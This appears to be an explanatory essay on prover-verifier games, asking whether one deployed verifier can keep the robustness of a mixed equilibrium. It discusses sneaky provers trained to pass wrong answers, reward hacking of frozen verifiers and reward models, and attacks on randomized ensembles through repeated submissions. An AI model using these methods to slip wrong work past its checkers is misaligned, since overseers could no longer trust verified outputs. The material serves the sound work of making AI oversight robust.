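# Can a single deployed verifier match the robustness of a mixed-strategy equilibrium?

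## Verifier games and what a mixed equilibrium guarantees

In a prover-verifier game, the prover submits an answer or an argument and tries to get it accepted, whether or not it is correct. The verifier accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score. The idea descends from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced into complexity theory in 1985. There, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker but trusted verifier that a statement is true. The system is complete if some prover can convince the verifier of every true statement, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one, except perhaps with a small probability. Machine-learning researchers have since used neural networks in both roles, in the hope that a small network can check the work of a much larger one, as a reader can follow a proof they could not have found.

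A verifier in such a game faces an opponent that adapts to it. The standard remedy in game theory is to choose at random among several verifiers, and a theorem quantifies the security this guarantees. Developers, however, usually deploy a single network. Asking precisely how much of the guarantee remains when one network replaces several requires a few definitions.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave the game its current name and incentives in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes". The two players therefore cooperate when the right answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". Only the competitive half is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), and this half determines how robust the verifier is. It can be treated as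 a separate game in which the prover chooses a wrong submission and the verifier's payoff is the probability of rejecting, or catching, it. Every candidate verifier must also accept correct work. Otherwise the game would be trivial, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless.

### Pure strategies, mixtures and the value

A pure strategy is one fixed way of playing. For the verifier, it is a single deterministic network, which always returns the same verdict on the same submission. A mixed strategy, or mixture, is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The verifier draws one network at random from this distribution and uses that network's verdict. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent.

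Let $A_{ij}$ equal 1 if network $i$ catches the wrong submission $j$, and 0 if network $i$ accepts it. Against a known network $i$, the prover picks a submission with the smallest entry in row $i$, so the network can guarantee only that payoff. The pure-strategy guarantee is the largest of these row minima, $\max_i \min_j A_{ij}$. With payoffs of 0 and 1, it equals 1 if some available network catches every wrong submission, and 0 otherwise. Intermediate values arise only when the payoff averages over many problems.

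A mixture with weight $p_i$ on network $i$ catches submission $j$ with probability $\sum_i p_i A_{ij}$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in every finite zero-sum game,

$$\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i A_{ij} \;=\; \min_q \max_i \sum_j q_j A_{ij}.$$

The left side is the most the verifier can guarantee itself by mixing over networks. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the prover can hold the verifier by mixing over submissions with weights $q_j$. The two sides are equal, and their common amount is the value of the game. An optimal mixture for the verifier and one for the prover form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The theorem applies in principle to networks with finite-precision weights and texts of bounded length, because they make a finite, though astronomically large, game.

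The game's value is never lower than the pure-strategy guarantee. A strategy's exploitability is the value minus the strategy's payoff against a best response, so an optimal mixture has exploitability zero. For real networks, researchers can measure only how badly a verifier does against the attacks they find. These attacks can expose weaknesses, but they may miss others that a stronger attacker would find.

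### Three verifiers and three exploits

Suppose the verifier can choose among three networks that all accept correct answers, and the prover can choose among three wrong submissions, or exploits. Each network accepts only one of the exploits in version A and two of them in version B.

| | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 | Exploit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, verifier 1 | missed | caught | caught |
| Version A, verifier 2 | caught | missed | caught |
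| Version A, verifier 3 | caught | caught | missed |
| Version B, verifier 1 | caught | missed | missed |
| Version B, verifier 2 | missed | caught | missed |
| Version B, verifier 3 | missed | missed | caught |

In version A, the uniform mixture puts weight 1/3 on each network and catches any exploit with probability 2/3. No other mixture does better, because some network must have weight at least 1/3 and the prover can send the exploit that this network misses. The value of the game is therefore 2/3. If the verifier is a single network and the prover knows which one, the prover can send the exploit it misses, which is caught with probability 0, so the network's exploitability is 2/3.

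Version B has a value of 1/3. The uniform mixture catches each exploit with probability 1/3. Any other mixture gives some network a weight below 1/3, and the prover then sends the exploit that only that network would catch. A single network known to the prover again guarantees 0, so its exploitability is 1/3. Uneven weights lower the guarantee in both versions. With weight 1/2 on verifier 1 and 1/4 on each of the others, the guarantee falls to 1/2 in version A and 1/4 in version B, so the exploitability is 1/6 and 1/12, respectively.

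The two versions also differ in how well a majority vote of the three networks could replace the random draw. A submission's acceptance rate is the probability that a verifier drawn from the mixture accepts it. Under the uniform mixture, each exploit has an acceptance rate of 1/3 in version A and 2/3 in version B, while correct answers have a rate of 1. A majority vote would therefore catch every exploit in version A and none in version B.

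Both versions leave out a fourth network that catches all three exploits. If the developer had one, the pure-strategy guarantee and the value would both equal 1, and the developer would have no reason to mix. Much of the practical disagreement is about whether a class of networks contains such a verifier and whether training can find it.

### Why deployment is a commitment

A developer who deploys a verifier moves first, as the leader, and the provers respond in the role of follower. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower plays a best response to the leader's choice, and the leader makes the choice that serves it best given that response.

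A leader who commits to a mixture loses nothing by moving first. In version A, the uniform mixture catches each exploit with probability 2/3 even if the prover knows the mixture's exact weights, provided that the prover submits before learning which network the verifier has drawn. If the verifier deploys a single network, the prover knows which one it faces. The verifier then gets only the pure-strategy guarantee, the maximum over networks of the minimum over provers, which is 0 in both versions of the example.

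The prover can take advantage of this using only accept-or-reject feedback, without a copy of the weights. Against a fixed network in version A, a prover that tries the exploits one after another needs at most three attempts to find the one that passes, and can then repeat it at will. A developer could draw the network once at random and keep the choice secret. That would preserve the 2/3 against a prover with one attempt and no prior information, but the protection would weaken as the prover received more feedback.

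In an interactive proof, the verifier commits publicly to a program but keeps its random choices hidden until the prover has answered. In the protocol of *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), a false claim survives a round only if a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d$ vanishes at a point the verifier has just drawn. This happens with probability at most $d/p$, where $p$ is the size of the field the point is drawn from. Over all rounds of the circuit problems in that work, the probability of accepting a false claim stays below $2^{-49}$. If the prover knew the points in advance, it could tailor its polynomials to them, and the bound would no longer hold.

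Two experiments show that an optimizer that moves second, after a learned verifier is fixed, can exploit it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a language model trained by reinforcement learning on the verdicts of a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, while GPT-4o graded 1,000 sampled queries at each checkpoint as a reference. After about 450 iterations the verifier's reward diverged from the reference score, which fell steeply towards the end of training. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a search that proposed 16 mutations per step and kept the highest-scoring one raised a frozen learned verifier's score to its maximum within about 15 steps. True quality then stayed at 0.178, whereas the same search against a sound verifier reached 0.869. The learned verifier was a shallow feature model and the test covered only 40 tasks, so the speed of the collapse may not carry over to language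 models.

During training, the obvious response is to keep updating the verifier. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that performance was lower on all five benchmarks tested when the verifier was frozen while the generator improved, and that the frozen verifier's error rate rose. Joint updates help a generator learn, but they don't determine which verifier network to deploy once the updates stop, and a prover can keep searching for that verifier's errors after deployment.

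### Where the mixture comes from

Nobody can write down the full payoff matrix for real networks, so training has to build it piece by piece. In double oracle, each side keeps a collection of the strategies found so far. A solver computes the equilibrium of the small game between the two collections, then each side trains a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture and adds it to its own collection. The collected verifiers form the population, and the equilibrium gives their weights. A run on version A might begin with verifier 1 and exploit 1. Verifier 2 joins because it catches exploit 1, the prover responds with exploit 2, and the new equilibrium splits the weight equally between the two verifiers. Verifier 3 then joins, catches both known exploits and takes all the weight until the prover finds exploit 3. The equilibrium then settles at 1/3 on each verifier, and no new strategy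 would improve either side's payoff. The guarantee of 2/3 applies to this weighted mixture and not to verifier 3 alone, which was a perfect best response when it joined but never catches exploit 3. With trained networks, each best response is only as good as the search that produced it, so a population that looks complete may still be vulnerable to an exploit the search missed.

### What prover-verifier systems train and what they keep

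In early work on prover-verifier games, Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the problem instance becomes known. If the verifier sees the instance before choosing its strategy, it can ignore the prover and pick the constant answer that happens to be right. If the prover chooses first, its best option is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. Reaching equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol only in the versions where the verifier chooses first and the instance appears afterwards. When both players choose simultaneously and the instance appears afterwards, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which the verifier ignores the prover.

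Anil and colleagues allow the verifier to play any weighted combination of base verifiers, but they assume that the base set contains a deterministic verifier that is complete and sound, which makes mixing unnecessary. In the three-verifier example, this amounts to assuming that the fourth network exists. The verifier-leading theorem therefore covers a case in which one network can secure the full value, and it does not estimate the loss when no such network is available.

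The experiments by Anil and colleagues also end with one network. They alternated gradient steps between the two players and aimed for a Nash equilibrium, because the gradients for a Stackelberg equilibrium take a lot of computation. They then froze the verifier and either continued to train the prover or optimised the messages directly. On a visual search task with 10-by-10-pixel images, the frozen verifier kept a precision of 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against optimised messages, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0.0 in both tests. These results are encouraging because they test a committed verifier directly, though the task has a simple sound rule (checking where the prover points). Anil and colleagues caution that deployment before the players have reached equilibrium "could potentially lead to unexpected behaviour".

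In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) loosened the restrictions on the players' strategies. They constructed a decision problem that has a valid protocol, but for which a verifier-leading equilibrium of the original game is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. They restored the correspondence for approximate equilibria by letting the players exchange several messages and scoring them by worst-case loss instead of expected loss. They also ran a code-checking experiment with GPT-4o as prover and GPT-4o-mini as verifier. In each of eight rounds, they fine-tuned the models from scratch on all earlier transcripts. The two best protocols raised test accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Because average accuracy can hide a blind spot, they also sampled ten runs per problem and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols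 also improved on the verifier trained alone by this measure.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on language-model verifiers in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of samples from the base prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained one prover in two roles: a "helpful" role, rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and a "sneaky" role, rewarded for incorrect and convincing ones. Only the data mixture carried over between rounds, so researchers were already restarting the models each round in 2024.

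The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against each round's verifier and counted the steps to a successful exploit. When the verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. These results cover only particular attackers with a fixed budget, and Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete. Like Anil and colleagues, they prove that verifier-leading equilibria match complete and sound protocols in an idealised game, but they acknowledge that neural networks have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently.

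This design mixes the prover's strategies, which does not give the verifier the guarantee of a mixed equilibrium. In Version A, if the prover plays all three exploits with equal probability, each of the three verifiers catches 2/3 of them, so each is a best response. A verifier trained on this mixture would perform as well as the equilibrium on its training distribution, but a prover that moved second would still defeat it every time. Training on old exploits yields a robust single network only if the network has the capacity to learn all the necessary defences at once. Kirchner and colleagues found that attacks became harder over training, which is some evidence that the network has much of that capacity on grade-school mathematics.

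*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) divides the prover's work between two models. A solver, trained only for correctness, finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong one. This split addresses the loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. The decoupled system reached 56.9% accuracy on the test set, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the older method.

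The verifier's training is much closer to the earlier design. Every round starts again from the base models and trains one verifier on a mixture of translators from all rounds so far, with weights proportional to $2^i$ for round $i$. After rounds 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Kim and Lee set this schedule by hand, whereas Kirchner and colleagues tuned the proportions as a hyperparameter. Neither set of weights comes from solving a game. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, which again suggests a more robust verifier. However, the evidence covers only two rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier.

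Researchers have used a similar routine to train reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to find responses that the target model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. They added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded. The final model supported three times as many steps of reinforcement learning as a conventional one before reward hacking appeared. The stopping rule estimates exploitability, but only for one method of attack.

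Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a verifier for individual reasoning steps on equal shares of correct steps and errors from current and past generators. They prove that a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies exists, but by a mixed strategy they mean the distribution of outputs from one network, not a distribution over several networks. The game is also not zero-sum, so von Neumann's theorem does not give it a value. A footnote adds a caveat that matters for deployment, which is that an equilibrium over policies need not correspond to any single setting of a network's weights, and gradient-based training need not find it. Juneja and colleagues do not claim to have found it. This caveat is in tension with their separate theorem of fast convergence to the equilibrium, because the proof relies on a concavity that holds for policies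 but typically fails for the weights that training adjusts.

Other recent systems differ mostly in how much past data their verifier trains on. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a discriminator trained on recent and historical samples to guard against cycling and forgetting. In *$V_1$* (2026), the verifier learns only from the current policy's solutions, and *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) likewise couples a reasoner with a discriminator that adapts alongside it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), prover-verifier games have mainly been used in training, to make a model's outputs easier to check. It names one exception, Self-Proving Models by Noga Amit and colleagues, in which a hand-specified verifier checks each answer at the time of use. That verifier must be sound against every prover, and its soundness comes from its specification rather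 than from training towards an equilibrium.

None of these systems keeps a population of verifiers and samples from it with equilibrium weights at deployment. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) comes closest with Weaver, a weighted ensemble that combines the scores of 33 reward models and language-model judges. Every member contributes to each decision and the combination rule is fixed, so a prover that moves second faces a larger verifier that is still a pure strategy, apart from any sampling by the judges.

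## Drawing a verifier at random for each decision

The most literal way to deploy an equilibrium mixture is to draw a network from the population at random for each submission, independently of earlier draws, picking network $i$ with probability $p_i$. This is called a randomized ensemble. It has to store every network, but if they are equally large, each decision takes only as much computation as running one of them.

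Drawing a verifier at random for each decision preserves the full value of the game in deployment, provided that the prover does not know the draw. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) state this condition for image classifiers in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. Their attacker knows every member network, including its gradients (how its outputs respond to small changes in the input), and can query the system without limit, but it cannot predict or influence the draw. A predictable random number generator would violate the condition, because the prover could work out which network it would face in each decision.

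The guarantee is also an average, so any particular wrong submission can still get through. In version A of the earlier example, where each of three verifiers misses a different one of three exploits, fresh draws catch about 667 of 1,000 wrong submissions, whatever mix of exploits the prover sends. Drawing one verifier at random and deploying it permanently has the same expected catch rate, but the errors are distributed differently. If the prover sends exploit 1 a thousand times, fresh draws let roughly 333 copies through, while the permanent draw lets through all 1,000 with probability 1/3 and none with probability 2/3.

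### When a mixture beats its best member

Mixing helps only if the members have different weaknesses. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues made this precise with a quantity they call the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player wins if two hidden coins match and the other wins if they differ. They measure robustness by adversarial risk, a classifier's error rate when an attacker may alter each input within a fixed limit. In a verifier game, the permitted alterations correspond to the wrong submissions the prover can make on a given problem.

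Take one input $x$, and let $V(x)$ be the total weight of the members that the attacker could fool if it could tailor a separate alteration to each of them. Let $T(x)$ be the largest total weight that a single alteration fools at once. Averaged over inputs, $V(x)$ equals the average of the members' individual risks, because an individual risk assumes an attack tailored to that member. Against the mixture, the attacker has to settle on one alteration before the draw, so the highest error probability it can cause on $x$ is $T(x)$. The matching penny gap at $x$ is the difference $V(x) - T(x)$, and it follows that

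$$R(p) \;=\; \sum_i p_i R_i \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[V(x) - T(x)\big],$$

where $R(p)$ is the adversarial risk of the mixture and $R_i$ that of member $i$.

Both versions of the three-verifier example fit the formula. The prover can fool each verifier separately, so $V = 1$ in both versions. A single exploit fools verifiers with a total weight of 1/3 in version A and 2/3 in version B. The gaps are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, which leaves risks of 1/3 and 2/3. Subtracting these risks from 1 gives the values of the two games.

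A mixture beats the best available single network exactly when the expected gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best network's risk. If the risks of two networks differ by $\delta$, an even mixture beats the better one only if the expected gap is above $\delta/2$. Adding a weak member for variety can therefore raise the average risk by more than it raises the expected gap.

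The gap can also be zero. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the example of classifiers with parallel decision boundaries. If two of these classifiers are vulnerable on the same input, one alteration fools both. The equivalent for verifiers would be several copies of one scoring network with different pass marks. A wrong answer that clears the highest pass mark clears them all, so drawing the pass mark at random adds no robustness. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct an infinite family of linear classifiers in which the attacker can fool any member but never two at once, and the mixture has a risk of 0 even though every member has a risk of 1.

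Their worked example lies between these extremes. It has four points in a plane, and the attacker can move any point by a distance of up to 1. Point 1 belongs to one class and has probability 1/2. Points 2, 3 and 4 belong to the other class and have probability 1/6 each. The available classifiers are straight lines. Under attack, no line can classify points 1, 2 and 4 all correctly, or points 1, 3 and 4. A line that fails on point 1 has a risk of at least 1/2, so the best lines classify point 1 correctly and fail on two of the others, for a risk of 1/3.

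Of these lines, $f_1$ is vulnerable at points 2 and 4, and $f_2$ at points 3 and 4. Against an even mixture of the two, the attacker succeeds half the time at points 2 and 3. It also succeeds half the time at point 4, because it can fool either line there but no single move fools both. Each of the three points contributes $1/6 \times 1/2 = 1/12$, so the total risk is 1/4. The formula gives the same answer, since the average risk is 1/3, the gap is 1/2 at point 4 and zero elsewhere, and $1/3 - 1/12 = 1/4$. The whole gain comes from point 4, where the two lines are vulnerable in different directions.

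These examples are small enough to solve by hand. Networks with real-valued weights have an infinite set of strategies, so von Neumann's theorem does not directly apply. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two players' guarantees still coincide if both may randomize and the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. An equilibrium then exists at least approximately.

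### An early success and its re-evaluation

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a mixture of classifiers can outperform any deterministic classifier. Their proof starts with an arbitrary classifier and the attacker's best response to it, then adds a second classifier that is a best response to that attack. A mixture of the two classifiers, with more than half the weight on the original, has a strictly lower adversarial risk than the original alone.

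The theorem depends on penalizing the attacker, either for each input it alters or for how far it moves them. Pinot and colleagues introduced the penalty to exclude pointless alterations, such as those that cannot change the verdict. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues later proved that, without the penalty, some fixed threshold on a mixture's acceptance rate is at least as robust as the random draw in yes-or-no problems, so mixing has no such universal advantage there.

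Pinot and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the first network on images altered to fool it (adversarial training) and the second on images altered to fool the first, then mixed the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The test attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. For the mixture, they used the expected loss over both networks. Under this attack, the mixture's accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, the mixture was slightly less accurate, at 0.80 compared with 0.83.

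The advantage disappeared when Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested the same design with a better attack. Using linear classifiers, they traced the weakness of adaptive PGD to its use of the expected loss. The gradient of that loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so adaptive PGD in effect attacks an averaged classifier that may not belong to the ensemble. Suppose a step to the left fools one member and a step upwards fools the other. The averaged attack moves diagonally and, with a limited budget, may fool neither, although either step alone would have succeeded half the time.

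Their replacement, ARC, goes through the members one by one, starting with the most heavily weighted. It estimates the smallest alteration that would fool each member and combines this with the alteration found so far, keeping the result only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. If all the members are linear and classify the original input correctly, ARC provably finds a successful alteration whenever one exists. For deep networks, it relies on local linear approximations and has no such guarantee.

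The table gives some of Dbouk and Shanbhag's results as the percentage of images classified correctly under attack. The mixtures follow the method of Pinot and colleagues.

| Images and network type | Single network, PGD | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
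| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

In each row, the mixture looks about 11 to 15 percentage points better than the single network under the old attack and 3 to 5 points worse under ARC. Giving adaptive PGD ten random restarts did not expose the weakness. With restarts, the measured accuracy of the first row's mixture was 62.95%, slightly higher than without them. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the weights and attacked each version with ARC. The best choice was always not to mix and to put all the weight on the adversarially trained network.

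Another of their tests resembles version A. They took three networks trained with DVERGE, a method designed to give the members of an ensemble different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on alterations made for the others and failed completely on alterations made for itself. If every alteration did this, an even mixture would have an accuracy of about $(0 + 0.87 + 0.87)/3 = 58\%$. Adaptive PGD reduced the mixture's actual accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%, so some single alterations must have fooled most of the networks at once.

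Estimating the value of a verifier game from a payoff matrix can go wrong if the matrix contains only exploits trained against individual verifiers. The population can then look like version A even though its members share weaknesses that nobody has searched for. Double oracle avoids this in principle, because it trains each new exploit against the current mixture, but it still needs a search method that is good at attacking mixtures, and adaptive PGD was not.

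### How much mixing can gain

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) shows when a randomized ensemble can be more robust than its best member. For two networks with adversarial risks $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, let $d$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool each network separately but not both with the same alteration. Mixing lowers the risk below that of the better network if and only if $d > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. The best mixture then uses each network with probability $1/2$ and has a risk of $(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - d)/2$. Otherwise, it is optimal to use the better network for every decision.

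The method of Pinot and colleagues does badly by this test because it trains a second network that the attacker can fool on essentially every input. Their first network, which was adversarially trained, withstood the attack on 42% of images. The attacker can target the second network on those images and the first network on the other 58%. The mixture gives the first network a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2, so by a rough calculation from their figures, its accuracy is at most $0.42 \times 0.8 + 0.58 \times 0.2 = 0.45$, compared with the reported 0.55. Attacking each network separately and keeping the more damaging result would have revealed the discrepancy.

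Larger populations have a general limit. If the risks of $M$ networks are $\eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$, any mixture of them satisfies

$$\min_{k} \frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; R(p) \;\le\; \eta_M.$$

A mixture is thus never worse than its worst member, and its risk can't be lower than the smallest of the ratios $\eta_k/k$. Version A reaches this lower limit, since its three verifiers each have a risk of 1 and their mixture has a risk of 1/3. In Version B, the mixture's risk stays above the limit because each exploit fools two verifiers at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag derive a rule of thumb for adding networks one at a time, which is that a network joining $m$ others should have a risk at most $1 + 1/m$ times that of the worst existing member.

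They then used this analysis to design a training method, BARRE, which trains each new member on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new member itself, and periodically recomputes the best weights. With five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy under ARC was 47.35%, against 41.99% for one adversarially trained network. Five networks that differed only in their random starting points reached 45.77%, so most of the gain came without deliberately making the networks diverse. With four members, BARRE scored 46.44%. A conventional ensemble, which runs all four networks and averages their outputs, scored about the same (46.34%) but used four times the computation.

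These results show that a randomized ensemble can be more robust than a single network of the same size, even under an attack designed for ensembles. But the gain is small compared with the theoretical limit. If all five members were as vulnerable as the first, the limit would be a risk of $0.58/5 \approx 0.12$, whereas BARRE's measured risk was 0.53. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that alterations made for one network tend to work on others, which makes a large $d$ hard to achieve.

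### The cost of repeated attempts

Even a perfect equilibrium mixture limits the prover's chances on each attempt, not over a series of attempts. If a wrong submission has acceptance rate $a$ and each attempt triggers an independent draw, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-a)^n.$$

The probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is $1 - (2/3)^5 = 0.87$ in version A and $1 - (1/3)^5 = 0.996$ in version B. A much lower acceptance rate only delays the prover. At 1%, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is still 0.63. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the acceptance rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

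Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They tested it on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. They also built a deterministic version by fixing the random seed, so every query used the same noise. When an attacker repeatedly submitted the same image, the randomized version became less robust with each attempt, even with 100 copies per vote, while the deterministic version always returned the same answer.

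That comparison holds the attacker's input fixed. A prover that can change its submission has other options, and version A shows how much they matter.

| Version A: verifier and prover | Success within 1 attempt | Within 3 | Within 5 | Acceptance of further copies after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw each time, any exploits | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1/3 |
| One secret permanent draw, same exploit each time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | all |
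| One secret permanent draw, different exploits in turn | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | all |
| One network known to the prover | 1 | 1 | 1 | all |

Fixing the network therefore protects against a prover that keeps repeating the same attempt, but not against one that tries different ones. Drawing a new network for each decision limits the damage after an exploit succeeds, because the prover never finds one that passes every time.

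Lucas and colleagues also report a case in which randomness helped against an attacker that optimises its input. DiffPure, another image defence, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct images from noise. Accuracy under attack was 67% with fixed noise, 83% when the system alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Lucas and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to the deterministic clean-up step. Fresh noise still added a substantial 21 points over fixed noise, though a stronger attack might narrow the difference, as happened with randomized ensembles.

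Random verdicts can also mislead a prover that is trying to learn the verifier's weaknesses, but the prover can undo part of that protection by repeating its submissions. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker raised its attack rate by 16.7% by submitting each probe several times and discarding those that received inconsistent answers. A prover facing a randomized verifier could similarly resubmit each exploit to estimate its acceptance rate, then concentrate on the exploits with the highest rates.

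Researchers disagree about the value of randomness partly because they count success differently. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure expected accuracy, whereas Lucas and colleagues ask whether the attacker ever succeeds. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) allow only one adversarial version of each starting image, because resubmitting it with trivial changes would inflate the success rate. Even under that restriction, attackers with full knowledge defeated all three randomized defences in the study, but more randomness forced the attacks to use more iterations or larger alterations.

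A verifier's expected payoff is a sensible measure when a system makes many separate decisions and each error does about the same harm. It is a poor measure when a prover has to succeed only once, for example by getting a single piece of malicious code through review. The same problem arises without malice if a developer generates many answers to a question and keeps one that the verifier accepts, because each answer is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake.

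Developers can limit the problem by restricting resubmissions or penalizing failed attempts. If a prover gains $g$ when a wrong answer is accepted and loses $c$ when it is rejected, cheating has a negative expected payoff when $ag < (1-a)c$. This requires $c > g/2$ in version A and $c > 2g$ in version B. A system could also return the same verdict whenever it receives the same submission, which leads to rules based on secret keys. But restrictions also hurt honest provers. If a tenth of the mixture's weight wrongly rejects a correct answer, a second attempt raises that answer's chance of acceptance from 0.90 to 0.99. In version A, a second attempt also raises an exploit's chance from 0.33 to 0.56.

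### Randomness in language-model verifiers

None of the experiments above used a language model as the verifier, but many language-model verifiers are already randomized. A language model writes by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. At any temperature above zero, two runs on the same submission can produce different verdicts. Each sequence of random numbers gives one deterministic way of judging submissions, so a single network sampled this way is formally a mixed strategy.

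That does not make it an equilibrium mixture, because training has not set the probabilities by solving a game, and every run uses the same weights. If a wrong proof persuades the model on almost every run, $T(x)$ is close to 1 and the random draws provide almost no protection. Hammond and Adam-Day counted the problems on which a verifier failed in all ten runs, which are the cases that resampling is unlikely to fix. The formula for repeated attempts also applies, because a prover that can resubmit gets a new draw from the model each time.

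Changing the temperature changes the mixture, sometimes for the worse. Consider a verifier whose verdict is a single token, and let $a$ be its probability of accepting a wrong answer at temperature 1. A temperature of $\tau$ raises the odds $a/(1-a)$ to the power $1/\tau$. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 therefore reduces the acceptance probability from 1/3 to 0.20 for one wrong answer but increases it from 2/3 to 0.80 for another. At temperature zero, the verifier always rejects the first answer and always accepts the second. No such simple formula applies to a verifier that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because temperature also affects which arguments it generates.

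A developer could instead ask the model to randomize, for instance by telling it to apply one of three checklists with equal probability. The guarantee would depend on how often the model actually chose each one. In version A, the guarantee is 1 minus the largest weight, so a model that picked one checklist 60% of the time would reduce it from 0.67 to 0.40. The prover might also influence the choice, because the model reads the prover's text. Dbouk and Shanbhag's definition of a randomized ensemble requires the draw to be independent of the input so that an adversary cannot tamper with it. A random number generator outside the model meets this requirement and applies the chosen weights exactly, so a developer has little reason to leave the draw to the model.

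## Fixed ensembles that decide by majority vote

A developer can avoid random draws by running a fixed panel of verifiers on every submission and returning the majority's verdict. If each member is deterministic, the panel is too, so resubmitting the same answer gains the prover nothing, and the developer has no draw to keep secret. A panel of $k$ equally large networks needs $k$ times as much computation per decision as a single draw. An equilibrium mixture may spread its weight over a huge number of networks, so this is practical only if a small panel can replace the whole mixture.

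### How few verifiers can replace a mixture

In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994), Lipton and Young proved that a short list of pure strategies can replace any mixture at a small loss. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the prover has $N$ possible submissions, the verifier can draw uniformly from a list of $k \ge \ln(N)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ networks, possibly with repeats, and come within $\varepsilon$ of the value of the game. The required length depends on $N$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on the number of networks in the original mixture.

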